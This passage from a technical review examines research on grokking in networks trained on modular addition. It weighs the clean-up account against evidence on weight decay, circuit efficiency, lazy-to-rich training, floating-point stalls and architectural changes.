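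The last two phases also overlap. The restricted loss keeps falling during clean-up, so the Fourier circuit is still getting stronger when test loss drops. In the 29 networks that Mehendale and Chopra measured, the restricted loss also fell steeply as test accuracy rose. The jump therefore probably comes from both a stronger circuit and less noise.

### Regularisation and limited data

The main support for the account is that the original design did not grok without regularisation. All three seeds generalised when Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout at rates of 0.2 or 0.5, but none did with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. They suggest that an L1 penalty discourages the Fourier algorithm by concentrating the computation in a few neurons. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too strong, since the smallest coefficient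 they tried was 1. Lin and Wang trained a different network on addition mod 97 with an L1 coefficient of 0.000005 and no weight decay, and it grokked.

The strength of weight decay also affects how long grokking takes, but the appendix is inconsistent about how. It states that stronger weight decay leads to faster grokking, yet the times it lists show the opposite: about 3,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000–10,000 at 1 and 20,000 at 3. The figure caption agrees with the statement, so the times for 0.3 and 3 are probably swapped. If so, raising weight decay from 0.3 to 3 cut the time to about a seventh.

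The amount of data has an equally clear effect. Networks with the largest training sets generalised immediately, but those trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues found the same effect in three other tasks. In five-digit addition, for example, a gap between training and test loss appeared when the network was trained on only 700 examples, but not when it was trained on new examples at every step.

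In the runs with new examples, the loss still fell in sudden drops, although the networks had almost no repeated examples to memorise. So clean-up isn't needed for a sudden improvement, though it can explain why generalisation comes late. Nanda and colleagues treat the suddenness as a separate part of grokking and only speculate about its cause.

### The cost of memorising

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, develop the idea into a theory with testable predictions. Once a network answers all its training pairs correctly, it can always lower the loss by making its logits larger, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call one solution more efficient than another if it produces larger logits for the same total weight. If the network contains both a memorised and a general solution, training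 strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other. Grokking follows if the general solution is more efficient but slower to learn.

They first checked this logic in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other wrong on unseen inputs. Training could only change the strength of each table. Test loss fell late when the correct table needed smaller weights for the same output and was slower to learn. It never fell when the correct table needed larger weights, and it fell immediately when both tables learned equally fast. The simulation shows that these conditions are sufficient for a late drop in test loss, but not that real networks meet them.

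To reach the same logits, a network that memorises should need larger weights with every extra training pair, while one that has learned the general solution should not. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions on addition mod 113, using networks trained on random answers to measure memorisation, since random answers can only be memorised. The size of the weights needed varied a lot between seeds, however, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than some of the general ones.

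Varma and colleagues' theory implies that there should be a critical training-set size below which memorising is more efficient than generalising. The strength of weight decay should affect how quickly a network reaches the more efficient solution, but not which solution is more efficient. This conflicts with how Nanda and colleagues explain their results at modulus 53, where networks generalised with a weight decay of 5 but not 1. They suggest that with so few pairs to memorise, only strong weight decay favours the general solution. On Varma and colleagues' theory, the networks with weaker weight decay may have just needed more time.

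### Splitting the logits

To measure both solutions in one network, Varma and colleagues split its logits into two parts. The logits for all pairs and candidate answers form a list of 113³ = 1,442,897 numbers. For each frequency k from 1 to 56, the values of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

form another list of the same length. Projecting the logits onto these 56 lists gives the trigonometric part, and Varma and colleagues treat everything left over as memorisation. The method uses all the frequencies, so it does not require knowing in advance which ones the network will rely on.

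The split is only approximate, as they acknowledge. Both solutions give the right answer a higher logit on training pairs, so the trigonometric part includes some of the memorised output. If a network had memorised 30% of the pairs and learned nothing else, its trigonometric logit for the right answer would be about 30% as high as its memorised logits. The method can also make the opposite mistake. If a network used only the Pizza algorithm, the method would count as memorisation the part of its logits that the Clock formula misses.

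In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, the trigonometric logit for the right answer overtook the memorised one by step 1,500. Test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. This order fits the three-phase account, although the bias in the split makes the trigonometric logit appear to overtake the memorised one earlier than it did.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

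The theory predicts that a network can lose the general solution if its training set becomes too small. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. The threshold was sharp and almost the same at every strength of weight decay, as predicted.

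This is the best evidence for the theory. The networks already fitted every pair in the smaller training set, which contained nothing new, so something other than fitting the data must have moved them back to memorisation. The obvious candidate is the penalty on large weights.

Near the critical size, weight decay should penalise the two solutions about equally, and a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues use the term "semi-grokking" for late generalisation that reaches only middling accuracy. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly showed it at the end of training, including one that finished at 83% test accuracy. Many others spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy before generalising fully. One stayed near 55% for about ten million epochs and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues expect that many of the semi-grokked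 networks would also have generalised fully with more training, so it is unclear how many had reached a stable mixture.

The results also show that efficiency is not the only factor. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached 70% accuracy, but networks that had first learned the whole table kept that accuracy with only 800–1,000 pairs. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. They do not explain why the general solution takes longer to learn, and they describe the theory's reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation.

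### Late generalisation with growing weights

Late generalisation does not always need weight decay. Power and colleagues saw it without weight decay in their division run, and Gromov's squaring perceptron groks under plain gradient descent. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) confirmed Gromov's result in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, using a perceptron of 100 hidden neurons trained on addition mod 23. They used squared error and no weight decay, and the total size of the weights rose during training. The training set contained 90% of the pairs, which left only 53 for testing.

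Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network's output f is almost a linear function of them:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ are the starting weights. The network fits the training data by recombining the features it started with. If those features suit the task badly, it generalises only when training later becomes "rich" and changes the features themselves.

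They tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. With a large α, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. Lowering α also worked in the transformer design of Nanda and colleagues, where the delay nearly vanished at α = 0.15.

This refutes the general claim that grokking requires weight decay or shrinking weights, but not the three-phase account of the original network. The transformer experiment changed the output scale and did not test whether weight decay was necessary. The two explanations are also compatible, because weight decay may force a network out of lazy training, as Kumar and colleagues suggest. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives weight decay a similar role, and adds that without it the transition tends to be much later and less sharp.

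### When rounding stops the training

The perceptrons of Gromov and of Kumar and colleagues used squared error, while the original transformer used cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss described earlier. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference explains why the transformer needed weight decay.

With cross-entropy, a network that already fits its training data can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, which leaves its answers unchanged. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation, the updates pointed largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Eventually the exponentials of the wrong logits become too small, relative to that of the right one, to change their sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the right logit exceeds the others by roughly 16. The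 loss then rounds to exactly zero, the right answer stops contributing to the gradient, and learning stalls. With squared error, scaling the logits past their targets raises the loss.

They tested the explanation in networks without weight decay:

- More precise arithmetic postponed the stall and let test accuracy rise further, but did not rescue networks trained on 40% of the pairs mod 113.
- Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly made perceptrons grok with the same 40%, while their weights grew substantially.
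- Removing the part of each update that lay along the current weights let a transformer learn subtraction mod 113 within 400 steps, without a memorisation phase.

These results weaken the main support for the clean-up account. If rounding errors stop training, a failure to grok without weight decay does not show that a network needs pressure towards smaller weights to grok. Weight decay may have helped mainly by limiting the growth of the logits. Prieto and colleagues also suggest that spikes in the loss can prevent training from stalling completely, which could explain why some networks grok with cross-entropy and no weight decay.

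But the experiments don't rule out clean-up when weight decay is present. Prieto and colleagues tracked accuracy and the size of the weights, not the memorised and Fourier parts of the logits. In the perceptrons whose weights grew, the Fourier part may have outgrown the memorised part without removing it. The results therefore limit the role of weight decay to certain combinations of network, loss and precision, but they are weaker evidence on whether the jump occurs when the Fourier part comes to dominate.

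### Brief changes in weight decay

To test how weight decay affects timing, Lin and Wang changed it for 500 epochs, then restored it and measured how much earlier or later the network generalised. They repeated this starting at every 25th epoch, with five increases and five decreases each time.

For addition, they used 16 perceptrons based on the design of Pearce and colleagues, with modulus 67 and a normal weight decay of 2. They took the first 16 seeds without selecting for clear grokking, and trained 68,320 altered copies of these networks. The largest change to the weight decay was 0.25, which alone would shrink or enlarge the weights by about 12% over the 500 epochs.

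Changing weight decay early in training had no consistent effect. Later in training, while test accuracy was still near chance, increasing weight decay brought generalisation forward and decreasing it delayed generalisation. Larger changes had larger effects. Lin and Wang describe the pattern as highly consistent across the 16 runs. This is good causal evidence that weight decay affects when models generalise on modular addition.

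It is weaker evidence for the three phases. If weight decay drove circuit formation from the end of memorisation, early changes should have had an orderly effect too, unless random differences between runs hid it. Lin and Wang also did not measure the Fourier and memorised parts in these networks, so the earlier generalisation could have come from faster circuit formation, faster clean-up or both. In their parity task, the effects became orderly while the total size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its value at the end of memorisation. Weight decay can therefore affect timing even when the weights are not shrinking overall.

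### Architectures that remove the delay

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the transformer so it could not use the length of its internal vectors. The network repeatedly rescales these vectors to length 1, and its logits must stay between −10 and 10. Yildirim trained ten seeds of each design on 30% of the pairs mod 113, and every network generalised.

| Network | Mean epochs, learning rate 0.0001 | Mean epochs, learning rate 0.0006 |
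|---|---|---|
| Standard, with layer normalisation | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Fixed length, weight decay 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Fixed length, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |

In the fixed-length networks, training and test accuracy rose together. Accuracy stayed above 99% when only five frequencies were kept in the logits, so the networks still relied on Fourier structure. Initializing the embedding with the cosines and sines of five frequencies reduced training time by only about 12–15% at the lower learning rate, so learning to place numbers on circles probably didn't take most of that time.

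These networks show that weight decay is unnecessary if the architecture limits the vectors and logits in another way. A standard network with the same kind of output layer still had a long delay, so limiting the logits alone was not enough. On permutations of five objects, the fixed-length networks memorised all their training pairs and stayed near chance on the rest in all ten seeds, while eight of ten standard networks generalised. A network can therefore memorise without using the length of its internal vectors, contrary to Yildirim's argument that memorisation relies on it. The results also show that the design's success depends on the task.

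Fixing the attention weights at one third per token also removed the delay in standard networks. Yildirim concludes that learned attention helps networks memorise. But equal attention also makes the network treat (a, b) and (b, a) alike, and this symmetry may matter more. Each training pair then also covers its mirror image, which acts as extra data, and more data shortens the delay. Perceptrons without attention can have long delays too, so learned attention cannot be the only cause.

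### A penalty that favours few frequencies

In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani encouraged the Fourier structure directly by applying an L1 penalty to the Fourier transform of the embedding and output weights. This pushes the network towards a few frequencies. They report that it bypasses grokking and speeds up training by up to three times.

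Training with the penalty comes closer to a causal test of the Fourier representation than tracking its growth, because the penalty changes the representation during training. But it also shrinks the weights, so a fair test would compare it with an equally strong penalty that does not favour particular frequencies. Dalal and colleagues also trained networks on several operations at once. Addition and subtraction shared frequencies, while addition and multiplication used different frequencies mixed in the same embedding dimensions. Applying the penalty to groups of dimensions separated the frequencies for addition and multiplication, which should make it easier to alter one operation without disturbing the other.
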